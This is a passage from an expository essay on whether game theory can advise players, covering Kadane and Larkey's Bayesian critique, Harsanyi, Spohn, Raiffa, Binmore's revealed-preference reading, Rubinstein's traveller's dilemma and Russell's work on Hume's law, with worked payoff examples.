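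| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Each with probability one third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paper earns 0.25 a round, or 25 over a hundred rounds if Ben does not change. The last row is the equilibrium mixture, which earns 0 in every column. With it, Ann gains nothing from Ben's habit, but she cannot expect to lose even if Ben knows that she is using it. Dyson (2019), in *Behavioural Isomorphism, Cognitive Economy and Recursive Thought in Non-Transitive Game Strategy*, describes such random play as the only technique that guarantees a player against exploitation.

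Paper has no such guarantee. If Ben has noticed what Ann is doing, or has been playing rock to lure her, he switches to scissors and she loses 1 a round. If she gives this probability *r*, paper's expected payoff is 0.25(1 − *r*) − *r*, which is positive only if *r* is below 0.2. In a long series she can return to the mixture when paper starts to lose, but each round against scissors cancels the expected gain from four rounds against his usual play. Brockbank and Vul's *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* found that people do exploit each other's patterns over 300 rounds.

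A Bayesian can treat all of this as a reason to think carefully about *r*, but she must deny that the mixture is ever the uniquely best choice. As with the coins in matching pennies, Ann gains nothing by randomising even if she expects Ben to do so. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory* (1982), makes the general point that a mixture of two options cannot be better than both of them. He also rejects the usual defence that randomising keeps a player's choice secret, because the opponent in a single simultaneous game can't observe the choice anyway. He grants that becoming unpredictable has practical value in repeated play.

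Someone who is willing to give up expected payoff for a guarantee can still prefer the mixture to paper. But advising the mixture then requires an additional assumption about what the player wants, and many players would rather have the 25.

### The exchange in *Management Science*

Harsanyi replied to Kadane and Larkey's paper in the same issue, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). He objected that they were ignoring important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He also complained that they told a player to use her own probabilities without "the slightest hint of how to choose these subjective probabilities". He thought the interesting problem was to turn mutual expectations of rationality into precise mathematics, and that they had dropped it.

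This information is valuable in some games, since Ann can work out what Ben will do by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies. But Kadane and Larkey don't forbid her to use it. If she has good evidence that Ben is rational, she should take it into account when forming her probabilities. They object to assuming that he is rational before looking at the evidence about him. The charge that they discard the information therefore goes too far, though the complaint about the missing hint is fairer.

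Harsanyi had accepted that a player needs a psychological theory when she faces "actually or potentially irrational opponents". Kadane and Larkey replied that most opponents fit that description. They proposed an empirically supported theory that would at least give probabilities for the strategies people might use, given the game and their psychological make-up. The two sides now disagreed partly about how common rational opponents are, which theorems cannot settle.

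Each side had made concessions. Harsanyi claimed only that, when players do not expect each other to be completely rational, normative game theory could help them "heuristically" to form reasonable expectations. According to Smith and von Winterfeldt, Kadane and Larkey accepted that solution concepts could serve as a basis for particular probability assignments, but denied that a player needs them to solve her problem. Used this way, an equilibrium is a hypothesis about Ben, which Ann may believe to whatever degree her evidence supports.

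Late in 1983 the journal printed three notes on the dispute. *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* treats the two approaches as "virtually first cousins" but argues that their differences matter to managers whose problems look like games. *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, which concentrates on bidding, seeks a middle ground with two models in which competitors respond partly to a rational analysis of their situation and partly to other things. Alvin Roth and Françoise Schoumaker discussed experimental evidence in *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. They had recently run an experiment, reported in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (1982), on how bargainers' subjective beliefs affect the outcome of bargaining. If such beliefs can change who gets what while the payoffs stay the same, an adviser who knows only the payoffs lacks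 information her client needs.

Kadane and Larkey's second paper, in the next issue, was much harsher. They called more than thirty years of game theory "cumulatively useless" for instructing people in conflicts and predicting what they do. The game theorist Martin Shubik replied in *Comment on "The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts"* (1983). He conceded that they had raised good questions, but he thought that replacing a game among several people with a separate one-person problem for each "solves no problems, it slurs over them".

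Shubik's objection is strongest for someone who has to understand the whole game, such as the designer of an auction. She needs to know what happens when all the bidders form beliefs about each other and act on them, and she can't work out from a list of private probabilities where those beliefs will settle. The objection is weaker for Ann, who only has to choose her own bid. Shubik later saw much of game theory's practical value outside computed solutions. In a 1987 address, he said applications to specific problems had "relatively modest worth", but he found considerable worth in what he called conversational game theory, which is informal advice on how to think strategically.

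### Whether rationality can supply the beliefs

Harsanyi's complaint about the missing hint would be decisive if Ann could use his own theory to work out what to believe. In a 1966 paper he held that the payoffs are the only independent variables and that they determine the probabilities rational players assign to each other's acts. Spohn thinks this is basically wrong. One of his examples is a zero-sum game, shown here with Ann and Ben as the players. Each number is what Ben pays Ann.

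| | Ben: left | Ben: centre | Ben: right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Ann: top** | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Ann: middle** | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| **Ann: bottom** | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Top and left form the only equilibrium, and top guarantees Ann at least 2. Yet if she expected Ben to play right, she would do better with middle, getting 4 instead of 3. Ben could rationally play right if he expected bottom, since he would then pay nothing. Ann would play bottom if she expected centre, and Ben would play centre if he expected middle, which is where the reasoning began. Ann can repeat these steps indefinitely without assuming that anybody makes a mistake. Even if both players are rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, no strategy in this game is ruled out.

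Spohn argues that game theorists confuse two kinds of rationality. An act is rational relative to the player's beliefs and desires, and maximising expected utility fully covers this kind. A belief is rational relative to evidence, and the description of the game contains very little evidence about what Ben will do. Spohn makes the same objection to Harsanyi and Selten's "tracing procedure", which starts from each player's initial probabilities and adjusts them step by step until they reach an equilibrium. He asks why Ann should change a well-informed estimate of Ben when she has learned nothing new about him. Harsanyi can reply that only equilibria can be solutions, but that is the claim in dispute.

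Spohn admits that he has no strict refutation, because philosophers do not agree on a complete list of principles for rational belief. He also proves an early version of Aumann and Brandenburger's result about known conjectures, but he calls the proof trivial and says the difficulty lies in the premise that the players know each other's probabilities. Suppose Ann argues that Ben can guess her probabilities because he knows what evidence she has about him, and concludes that her probabilities must be the equilibrium ones. She is then no longer using the evidence that was supposed to let Ben guess them.

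Spohn's own answer is that experience can explain why players hold equilibrium beliefs. When two players repeat a zero-sum game with only one equilibrium, each responding to what the other has done so far and learning from it by ordinary rules of evidence, both the frequencies of their choices and their beliefs approach that equilibrium. He concedes that the result hardly extends beyond two-person zero-sum games.

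### Advising one side

Howard Raiffa came to a similar view through giving advice. He had written a standard textbook of game theory with Luce in the 1950s, and Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls how his interest moved to subjective probability and business decisions. Since his first job, he had asked who the decision makers were and what advice he would give them. By 1982 he wrote that game theory deals with how "ultrasmart, all-knowing people" should behave and has little to say to "Mr. X". He preferred advice that is prescriptive for the client and descriptive about everyone else, in which the adviser helps the client to be as rational as she can and forecasts how her opponent will actually behave.

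Advice based on a player's own beliefs can differ from equilibrium advice, as in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins a painting and pays what she bid. The painting is worth 100 to Ann, and from Ben's past bids she thinks he is equally likely to bid anything between 40 and 80. A bid of *b* in that range wins with probability (*b* − 40)/40 and gains her 100 − *b* if it wins. Her expected gain is largest at *b* = 70, where a 0.75 chance of gaining 30 is worth 22.5. Suppose an adviser instead uses a textbook model in which each bidder's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In that model's equilibrium, each bidder bids half of what the painting is worth to them, so he tells Ann to bid 50. Given her beliefs about Ben, that bid has a 0.25 chance of gaining 50, so her expected gain is only 12.5.

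But if Ben follows the textbook, he never bids above 50, and Ann gains 50 by bidding 50 and only 30 by bidding 70. Bidding 70 instead of 50 therefore earns her 10 more if her forecast is right and 20 less if Ben is an equilibrium bidder. If she had to choose between these two bids, she should bid 70 only if she thinks her forecast is more than two-thirds likely to be right.

Smith and von Winterfeldt think most researchers in decision analysis have come to prefer Raiffa's one-sided approach to full equilibrium analysis. Both are decision analysts, and the field's preference is not evidence that clients do better with that approach.

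### Cutting the regress

When Ann chooses, she needs only a probability for each of Ben's possible moves, and she can average over everything else. But Ben's move may depend on what he expects her to do, so the regress of beliefs about beliefs that Kadane and Larkey dismissed can come back while she is forming those probabilities.

In 1967 and 1968, Harsanyi found one way to handle the endless hierarchy of players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. He gave each player a "type", which specifies the player's payoffs and beliefs, and assumed that all players start with the same prior over the types and update it on what they learn. This fits the hierarchy into an ordinary game. But the method depends on the common prior, and a player has no obvious way of discovering such a prior in a stranger. Even with a common prior, the theory looks for an equilibrium of the new game.

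*Adversarial risk analysis*, which statisticians have developed since 2009, ends the regress by using Ann's own uncertainty about Ben. Chance's *Adversarial Risk Analysis* argues that the hyper-rational opponent of classical game theory and the opponent of classical risk analysis, who has no more purpose than nature, are both wrong for settings such as auctions and counterterrorism. In the newer method, Ann puts probabilities on what Ben wants, what he can do, what he believes and how he reasons. She solves his decision problem for each possibility, which gives her a probability for each of his moves, and then chooses her best response.

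In rock-paper-scissors she might consider three possibilities for how Ben is thinking. With probability 0.6 he is not thinking about her and follows his old habit. With probability 0.3 he expects her to exploit the habit with paper, so he plays scissors. With probability 0.1 he expects her to foresee the scissors and play rock, so he plays paper. Overall, he plays rock with probability 0.3, paper with probability 0.25 and scissors with probability 0.45. Her best choice is rock, with an expected payoff of 0.2. Paper, which looked good before, now has an expected payoff of -0.15.

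So she can stop the regress without assuming equilibrium, but her best choice may depend on where she stops it. If she changes the three weights to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, paper is best again. The method doesn't fix those weights, and adding a fourth version of Ben might change the answer again. Recent work on the method deals with computation as well as modelling, because each further layer of "what he thinks I will do" puts another uncertain decision problem inside the last. An equilibrium analyst avoids choosing the weights and the stopping point only by putting all the weight on one hypothesis about how Ben reasons.

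Psychology may offer better starting points. Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017), in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*, propose that players predict each other by simulation. Ann imagines having Ben's aims and beliefs, works out what she would do with them, and expects him to do the same. In their stag hunt example, she supposes that Ben expects her to hunt stag, concludes that he will too, and hunts stag herself. Her conclusion depends mostly on what she supposes Ben expects, and Larrouy and Lecouteux acknowledge that people who simulate others tend to make them too much like themselves. If Ben always picks the safest option, he will hunt hare and her prediction will be wrong.

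Simulation can also make Ann's forecast depend on her own choice, which the comparison with rain does not allow for. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma she is 90 per cent sure that the other suspect will choose whatever she chooses. Her expected payoff is then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from silence and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from confession, even though confession is dominant. A defender of dominance will say that her choice cannot influence a suspect in another cell, so she should not count the correlation in favour of silence. The advice to maximise expected payoff given one's beliefs does not settle this disagreement until someone specifies which beliefs to use.

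In *Elicitation for games*, Kadane, Levi and colleagues (2011) argue that an adviser can find out a player's probabilities for an opponent's moves the same way as for any other uncertain event. For example, he can offer Ann a choice between a prize if Ben hunts stag and the same prize with a known probability, and vary that probability until she is indifferent. That would make the advice usable, but the method measures Ann's belief whether or not it is well founded. Raiffa and his colleagues asked business experts for ranges that should have contained the true value half the time, but the ranges contained it only about a third of the time. Ann may be overconfident about Ben in the same way. If she lowers her estimate of the chance that he plays rock from 0.5 to 0.4 and splits the rest equally between paper and scissors, paper's advantage over the equilibrium mixture falls from 0.25 to 0.1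 a round. She should then bet on his habit only if she puts the chance of a trap below one in eleven.

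## The view that game theory states only conditionals

Defenders of equilibrium and defenders of personal probabilities disagree about what a player should do, but both expect her to learn it from a theory of games. A third group of writers denies that she can. The best-known statement of this view comes from *Games and Decisions* (Luce and Raiffa 1957), a textbook Raiffa co-wrote before he turned to advising one side in a game. Luce and Raiffa arrive at it through a game in which Ben pays Ann the number of dollars shown.

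| | Ben: W | Ben: X | Ben: Y | Ben: Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Ann: 1** | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **Ann: 2** | 0 | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| **Ann: 3** | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **Ann: 4** | 16 | 4 | 2 | 25 |
| **Ann: 5** | 9 | 3 | 0 | 20 |

Strategy 3 guarantees Ann at least 4, which is more than any other strategy guarantees. Ben can hold her to 4 by playing X, and each of his other strategies could lose him more than 4. Strategy 3 and X are also best responses to each other, so they form an equilibrium.

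Ann may still have doubts, because Ben might be tempted by column Y, where the payments have the smallest total, and strategy 2 would then bring her 8. If she thinks he will play Y with probability *s* and X otherwise, strategy 2 has an expected payoff of 3 + 5*s* and strategy 3 has 4 + *s*, so strategy 2 is better if *s* exceeds one quarter. But if Ben expects her to play strategy 2, he can switch to W and pay her nothing.

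Luce and Raiffa say they would certainly choose strategy 3, but would not call someone irrational for choosing differently. Game theory, they write, "does not attempt to prescribe what he should do". On page 63 they call it "(conditionally) normative", meaning that it is about how people should behave if they wish to achieve certain ends. They then say that it does prescribe, "for given assumptions". This is consistent with their earlier statement if the assumptions include an aim, such as wanting the highest guaranteed payment. Luce and Raiffa leave it to the people in a real conflict to decide whether that aim matters to them.

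Luce and Raiffa take an example from a study by O. G. Haywood that shows where such an aim can come from. During the Second World War, General Kenney had to decide where to look for a Japanese convoy that could sail north or south of the island of New Britain. If he concentrated his aircraft on the northern route, he could expect two days of bombing whichever way the convoy went. Concentrating them on the southern route would give him an expected three days if it went south but only one if it went north. Under American military doctrine, commanders were supposed to plan for what an enemy could do rather than what they thought he would do. Luce and Raiffa translate this into the rule of choosing the option with the best guaranteed result, which here means searching the north.

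So the instruction depended on the doctrine as well as the arithmetic. A commander free to act on his own forecast should have searched the south if he thought the Japanese were more likely than not to take the southern route. In fact, both sides chose the north. The Japanese suffered severe losses, although the northern route was at least as good for them as the southern one whatever Kenney did.

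### Defining "rational"

Rapoport (1992), in *Game Theory Defined*, treats the normative theory of decisions as a branch of mathematics. He argues that it can prescribe a decision once someone has defined "rational decision" precisely enough. He was replying to the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose critique of the prisoner's dilemma treated game theory as a description of how people behave. Rapoport answered that Wildavsky's conclusions therefore had no bearing on game theory.

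Treating game theory as a set of conditionals protects it from evidence about behaviour, but makes its conclusions depend heavily on how it defines a rational choice. In the stag hunt, a theorist who defines a rational choice as the one with the highest guaranteed payoff can prove that both hunters should go for hares. Another theorist, who defines it as each player's part in the equilibrium that is best for everyone, can prove that both should go for the stag. Both definitions are precise and both proofs are valid. A hunter deciding which proof to follow needs a reason to prefer one definition, and she will not find that reason through more deduction.

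Harsanyi's remark that game theory is a "purely formal theory" sounds similar, but he was talking about prediction. In the 1966 passage that Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen quote, he says the theory lacks empirical content because it states only what will happen if all participants have consistent preferences and follow them consistently. Assumptions about what those preferences are give it empirical content. He still defended normative game theory against Kadane and Larkey in 1982, and he looked with Selten for the one equilibrium that rational players should choose in each game.

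Rapoport's point removes part of the tension, since a formal theory can prescribe once it has a definition of rational play, and Harsanyi had one. But Harsanyi's "if" refers to all the participants. The conditional is acceptable as a forecast about Ann and Ben, but as advice to Ann it depends on both of them following their preferences consistently, and she can make sure only that she does.

Harsanyi also produced a result that explains some players' behaviour but does not help them choose. Suppose that in matching pennies Ann slightly prefers heads on some days and tails on others, that Ben's tastes vary in the same way, and that neither can see the other's mood. Each plays the face he or she prefers that day. Harsanyi showed in 1973 that this kind of play corresponds to the mixed equilibrium of the original game, because Ann's choice looks to everyone else like a coin toss. Ann herself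 never tosses a coin, and the result gives her no reason to. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen comment that this account of randomising works if game theory is a framework for analysis, but not if it is supposed to prescribe.

### Payoffs that record choices

Some economists think that game theory cannot contain advice because, on the revealed-preference reading, a payoff only summarises what a player does or would choose. Binmore has defended this reading in several books, and Lehtinen (2011) quotes his argument at length to attack it in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*. Here is Binmore's argument, with Ann and Ben as the two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma.

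1. A modeller asks what Ann would do if she knew that Ben was going to stay silent. She would confess, so the modeller writes a larger number for confessing (3) than for staying silent (2).
2. The modeller asks what she would do if she knew that Ben was going to confess. She would confess again, so the modeller writes 1 for confessing and 0 for staying silent.
3. Since Ann would confess in both cases, her choice does not depend on what she knows about Ben. If she is consistent, she will also confess when she knows nothing about his choice.
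4. Anyone whose choices produce this table therefore confesses. If Ann stays silent, either she is inconsistent or the modeller has written down the wrong game.

On this account, the modeller gives confessing the higher payoff because Ann would confess, so it is "nonsense" to say that she confesses because the payoff is higher. Binmore calls this mistake the "causal utility fallacy". He thinks the long dispute over whether rational people can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma comes from a simple misunderstanding, since people who cooperate are playing some other game.

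The argument leaves very little for an adviser to do. Suppose Ann goes to one because she can't decide whether to confess. He can't fill in the first column of the table until she tells him what she would do if Ben stayed silent, and once he has filled in both columns, he can only repeat her own answers to her. People also want advice because they might be making a mistake, but on this reading Ann can't be mistaken about her payoffs, only inconsistent. If she would confess whenever she knew Ben's choice, whatever it was, but stays silent when she doesn't know it, the adviser can point out the inconsistency but can't use the table to work out which of her choices she should change.

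### Choices that nobody gets to make

Lehtinen agrees that a player who is really in a prisoner's dilemma should confess, but he denies that Binmore's argument shows it. Each suspect has to choose without knowing what the other will do, so neither ever chooses between two certain outcomes. Asking what Ann would do if she knew Ben's choice describes a different situation. If choices in other situations count, Lehtinen says, one could also ask whether Ann would prefer that both stay silent or that both confess, and she would prefer that both stay silent. He wants theorists to leave both kinds of imaginary choice out of the analysis.

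Binmore might reply that if Ben's choice were already fixed, Ann could bring about either outcome in a column on her own, whereas neither suspect alone can choose between joint silence and joint confession. The objection is harder to answer when players move in turn, as in Lehtinen's example, where Ann first goes left or right and Ben then chooses between two outcomes.

| Ann's move | If Ben takes the first option | If Ben takes the second option |
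| --- | --- | --- |
| **Left** | Ann 2, Ben 4 | Ann 0, Ben 3 |
| **Right** | Ann 3, Ben 2 | Ann 0, Ben 3 |

If Ann goes right, Ben will take 3 for himself instead of 2 and leave her with 0, so she goes left and gets 2. Someone who inferred her payoffs from her move would wrongly conclude that she prefers this outcome to the one that would give her 3. She gave up her favourite outcome because Ben would not have let her have it.

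Lehtinen also borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which Darcy can propose to Elizabeth or not, but only she can accept or refuse him. No choice Darcy could make, inside or outside the game, would show that he would rather be accepted, but nobody could write down his payoffs without knowing this preference.

Lehtinen accepts a weaker version, in which payoffs describe what players would choose if someone could offer them the outcomes directly. A theorist still has to argue that players will use their dominant strategies. That is easy for the two suspects, since confessing gives each of them a payoff 1 higher whatever the other does. But the conclusion is a conditional, that anyone who values the outcomes this way and maximises expected payoff will confess. It is not true by definition that everyone in Ann's position will confess, since a confused suspect might value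 the outcomes this way and still keep quiet.

The definitional argument doesn't carry over to other solution concepts either. Backward and forward induction sometimes recommend different moves in the same game, so the two recommendations can't both be true by definition. Binmore himself wrote in 1996 that if theorists may assign the payoffs after seeing how people play, any behaviour in a finite game of perfect information is compatible with backward induction. He did not consider this a defence of backward induction, which he regards as a doubtful account of rational play.

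### A quarrel about what a game is

Philosophers have wanted more from the theory than consistency. Sugden noted in his 1991 survey that economists are often said to have an instrumental conception of rationality, going back to Hume, in which reason finds the means to ends it does not choose. He treated it as an open question whether this conception can give the modern theory of rational choice a consistent foundation. In *Rationality in action*, published in the journal *Mind*, Hollis and Sugden (1993) judged game theory by how well it performs as a normative theory of decision. They found it disappointing and concluded that the economic conception of rationality is inadequate.

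Chantale LaCasse and Don Ross replied in *The Microeconomic Interpretation of Games* (1994) that this conclusion rests on a misunderstanding of what microeconomists mean by a game. Their reply was part of a larger defence of microeconomics against philosophers, who they thought had often viewed it from distorting perspectives. They blamed this partly on the historical accident that followers of Karl Popper had dominated the philosophy of economics from the beginning.

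In the stag hunt, two hunters who fully understand the payoff table, and who each know that the other is rational, still have no reason to hunt the stag unless they expect the other to hunt it. This is a failure for someone who wants an account of reasons, because most people think there is some reason to hunt the stag. Someone who uses games to describe incentives can treat it as a finding that the incentives alone leave the hunters' behaviour open, so an economist who wants to explain what they do has to look at habits, conversations or past hunts.

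The reply defends game theory by giving up its claim to offer advice. If a game does not describe anyone's reasons, it cannot be faulted for describing them badly, but its payoff table also cannot explain why a suspect *ought* to confess. A teacher who tells students that confession is the only rational choice, and then answers objections by saying that payoffs merely describe choices, is using "payoff" in two senses and needs to settle on one.

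### What goes into the numbers

If payoffs represent what a player wants, or what she has good reason to want, they no longer depend on the decision she has yet to make, and an adviser can base his advice on them. He then has to justify the payoffs in the table.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Someone who sympathises is worse off when another person suffers, while someone who is committed does what she thinks right even if another choice would leave her better off. Sen argues that theories built on a single ranking of outcomes miss this distinction. Binmore answers, in the passages that Lehtinen discusses, that sympathy and commitment belong in the payoffs like every other motive, and that a critic who adds them later has changed the game.

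Suppose Ann has promised Ben to stay silent, and keeping the promise is worth *v* to her.

| Ann's payoffs | Ben stays silent | Ben confesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ann stays silent** | 2 + *v* | *v* |
| **Ann confesses** | 3 | 1 |

If *v* is greater than 1, silence is her dominant strategy and she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma; if it is less than 1, confession is still dominant. Binmore's reply is a sensible rule for building models, because a theorist who leaves out the promise has described the wrong situation. But Ann may want to know how much her promise ought to count against a longer prison sentence, which amounts to asking what *v* should be. An adviser has to answer that question before he can draw the table.

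Sen also describes a guest who takes an apple from a bowl that holds two but declines when only one is left. If the options are "apple" and "no apple", she looks inconsistent. Binmore removes the inconsistency by describing the options more fully, so that taking the last apple includes a breach of etiquette. Lehtinen objects that a theorist can do this only if he already knows about the etiquette, which he cannot learn from the guest's choices alone. If theorists may redescribe the options whenever somebody's choices clash, nobody will count as inconsistent. An adviser could then no longer tell Ann that her choices do not fit together, and so could not give even the little advice that was still possible on the revealed-preference reading.

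Consistent choices can also mislead. Lehtinen imagines a man who loathes milk but drinks it when he dines with a group of Bedouin, because he has heard that refusing would be very rude. A theorist who records only "milk" and "no milk" would find his choices consistent. But at home in Germany the man would always refuse milk, so a host there who relied on the record would be wrong to serve it to him.

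What players want may also change during a game. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen describe a dieter who can walk home past a bakery or take a detour. The baker can pay to spray the smell of fresh bread outside her shop. When the dieter leaves work, she would rather not buy a bun. The standard theory fixes her payoffs at that point, so the smell can make no difference and the baker should save her money. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen find this implausible because such tricks often work.

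An adviser to the dieter must choose between what she wants at the office and what she will want outside the shop. If he says that the diet reflects her better reasons, he is making a judgement about her life, and he might be right. He might also insist that a promise should count for Ann even if she has stopped caring about it. Game theory does not help him make either judgement, and it is a further question whether wanting something gives a person any reason to pursue it.

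### Models as fables

Luce and Raiffa think that game theory prescribes actions for people who have the right aims, but Ariel Rubinstein, one of the best-known living game theorists, thinks that it gives no advice even to those people.

Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, describes game theory as an abstract inquiry into the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, not as an attempt to predict what they do. Much of the paper is about the word "strategy". In the short centipede game, Ann's equilibrium strategy is to stop at the first move, but it must also specify what she would do at move 3, which she can never reach if she follows it. No ordinary plan includes instructions for what to do after abandoning the plan. Theorists need this extra instruction because Ben's choice at move 2 depends on it. Rubinstein concludes that it is better read as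 Ben's belief about Ann than as something Ann plans. An adviser who gave Ann the whole strategy would be telling her partly what to do and partly what Ben believes about her.

Rubinstein also thinks a realistic model should match the situation as the people in it perceive it, which may differ from its physical rules. Such a model can help a player see how she and others are thinking, but an adviser who knows they have misjudged their situation needs to start from the facts.

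In *Economic Fables*, Rubinstein discusses the traveller's dilemma. Two travellers have lost identical souvenirs, and an airport clerk knows only that each was worth between 180 and 300 dollars. The clerk asks the travellers separately to name a price in that range and promises to pay each of them the lower price. If the prices differ, he adds 5 dollars to the payment of the traveller who named the lower price and deducts 5 dollars from the other's.

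If both name 300, both receive 300. But a traveller who expects the other to name 300 does better with 299, which brings her 304. If she thinks the other has worked this out too, she should name 298, and the same reasoning leads down to 180, the only equilibrium.

Rubinstein put the problem to more than 13,000 people through a website. A third were students in game theory courses, and half had been invited to his public lectures. Of them all, 45 per cent named 300 and only 20 per cent named 180. Another 19 per cent chose prices from 295 to 299, and they typically took longer to answer than those who chose 300. Someone who names 180 can receive 185 at most, whereas 298 or 299 would bring an average of 262 against these respondents. Rubinstein says that the sample does not represent any wider population. The money was also imaginary. Still, he would not recommend the equilibrium price to anyone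 playing against a randomly chosen respondent. He suspects that most of those who named 180 had applied the concept of equilibrium without using their common sense.

His suggestion of 298 or 299 is also advice, and it is good if the data are reliable. But he reached it by calculating the best reply to other people's recorded choices, as Kadane and Larkey would have wanted, and did not use the proof that 180 is the only equilibrium.

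Rubinstein (2016), in *Comments on Economic Models, Economics and Economists*, compares a good model to a good story. He begins his undergraduate course by reading a Chekhov story in which an employer tricks a nanny to teach her to stand up for herself. He says such stories inspire ideas and clarify situations, and he finds economics useful in the same way. He would judge a model by whether its assumptions are believable, not by whether its conclusion comes true. He thinks that training in game theory gives nobody a special claim to advise others on strategy, and that a clever person who knows the situation well will do at least as well without it.

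He told Sophie Roell in *The best books on Game Theory* that he had never seen a theorist give advice based on the theory that was more useful than a layman's. He said that game theorists can be brilliant and sensible people whose advice is worth having, but that the public confuses their personal abilities with the power of the theory. His main reason is that abstraction removes most of the details that matter in real life. So even if Ann wants exactly what a player in a model wants, her situation is different from the player's.

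Rubinstein has never seen such a case in his long career, which is some evidence for his view, but it doesn't establish his claim that game theory "categorically" cannot help. Other theorists point to markets they helped design, such as the American spectrum auctions of 1994, though Rubinstein thinks the press wrongly credited game theory with their success. The loss of detail isn't decisive on its own, since people can find the station with a map that leaves out nearly everything. Rubinstein would need to show that game-theoretic models usually leave out what the decision depends on. The traveller's dilemma supports him here, because the equilibrium analysis omits what other people are likely to name.

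Robert Aumann judged the theory by another standard in a 1985 essay on what game theory is trying to accomplish. He tested a solution concept by how well it helps people understand many different situations and the connections between them, and he gave less weight to whether its definition sounds plausible. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen quote the essay's description of mixed equilibria as "intuitively problematic". By Aumann's test this need not matter much. If mixed equilibria help people understand enough situations, theorists should keep the concept, even though Ann still has no reason to toss her coin in matching pennies.

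Aumann therefore judges a concept by its record over many games, while Rubinstein judges each model separately, as a reader judges a story. A concept could pass Aumann's test without ever helping a player choose. Rubinstein admires his work but objects when Aumann comments on politics with the authority of a great game theorist, because success in illuminating models does not give anyone that authority.

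### Plans that fail and outcomes that cannot last

Rubinstein allows that a story can show that an outcome is possible, which is enough to refute a claim that it never happens. For instance, the prisoner's dilemma shows that two people can choose rationally and still miss a result that both know would be better for both of them. It shows this even if no suspect has ever had those payoffs, and it doesn't recommend anything to anyone.

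A conditional can also show that a plan is inconsistent. Suppose Ben runs the only café on a square and Ann is thinking of opening another. If she stays away, she gets 0 and he gets 4. If she opens, Ben can share the trade, which gives them 2 each, or start a price war, which leaves both with −1. Ben announces that he will start a price war if she opens. If Ann believes him, she will stay away. But once her café is open, a price war gives him −1 and sharing gives him 2, so if he acts on his payoffs, he will share.

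Ben cannot have these payoffs, act on them when the time comes and also carry out his threat. A theorist can prove this, but it doesn't follow from the proof which of the three Ben should give up. He could drop the threat and accept a competitor, or he could sign a contract with his customers that obliges him to undercut any rival, which would change the game and make the threat believable. A friend of Ann's might use the same proof to encourage her to open.

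In *Economic Fables*, Rubinstein describes one interpretation of Nash equilibrium as a stable norm, a rule that each person does best to follow if she expects the others to follow it. The norm of asking for as much as possible is not stable, since a traveller who expects the other to ask for 300 dollars gains 4 dollars by asking for 299. The norm of asking for as little as possible is stable. That might suit the clerk if the souvenirs were really worth 180 dollars, but it would not suit the travellers, who could use the same reasoning to protect the norm they prefer. If they agree in advance to pool their payments and split them equally, undercutting by a dollar brings in 304 + 294 = 598 dollars instead of 600, so each gets 299 dollars instead of 300 and neither gains.

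Even the claim that "this norm cannot last" is conditional on the travellers caring only about money, which Rubinstein says is probably unrealistic, and on their noticing the extra 4 dollars from undercutting and having the chance to act on it. Nearly half of his respondents asked for 300, but they answered only once, so they had no chance to learn from being undercut.

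## When a conditional about means supports an "ought"

Advice about strategy usually has the form "you want this, that is the only way to get it, so you ought to do that". Suppose Ann wants venison and can get it only by hunting stag. An adviser concludes that she ought to hunt stag. The inference sounds natural even though "ought" appears only in the conclusion, and the premises describe only a desire and a fact about hunting. Luce and Raiffa's position depends on this kind of inference, since they held that game theory prescribes actions for people who have certain aims.

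### What logic rules out

In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, the philosopher Gillian Russell calls the is-ought gap Hume's law. As a blanket ban on drawing normative conclusions from descriptive premises, the law is false. Arthur Prior showed this in 1960 with arguments about tea. In a review of Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, Pigden (2025) presents these arguments as a dilemma.

"Tea-drinking is common in England" entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because an either-or statement is true whenever one half of it is. If this either-or statement is normative, Prior has derived a normative conclusion from a fact about tea-drinking. If it is not normative, he can combine it with the factual premise that tea-drinking is *not* common in England and derive that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is a normative conclusion from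 premises that are not normative.

Nobody would act on either argument, and logicians have tried to explain why. Pigden proposed in 1989 that the "ought" in the first conclusion is idle, because the argument stays valid if "ought to be shot" is replaced with "are hedgehogs". Ann can likewise infer that either stag has the highest expected payoff or she ought to burn her bow, but this gives her no reason to burn it.

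Russell's book *Barriers to entailment* (2023) contains a more general repair. In the standard logic of obligation, "Ann ought to hunt stag" is true if she hunts stag in every ideal world, meaning every possible situation in which things are as they ought to be. If we keep all the facts and change only which worlds count as ideal, "Tea-drinking is common in England" stays true, but "Ann ought to hunt stag" may become false, because she might be catching hares in the new ideal worlds. Russell counts a set of premises as descriptive if no such change affects its truth. She proves that descriptive premises do not entail a conclusion whose truth can be affected by such changes, unless the conclusion stays true through every such change whenever the premises hold.

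The exception covers Prior's first argument, because the fact that tea-drinking is common makes the either-or statement true whatever the ideal worlds are like. His second argument is not a counterexample, because its premises taken together are not descriptive. If tea-drinking is not common, the either-or premise is true only if New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The adviser's inference fails Russell's test. Ann can want venison, and stag can be the only source of it, while the ideal worlds contain no stag hunting. The premises are then true and the conclusion is false. Any argument from a payoff table and some probabilities to "so play this strategy" fails in the same way, however much mathematics it uses.

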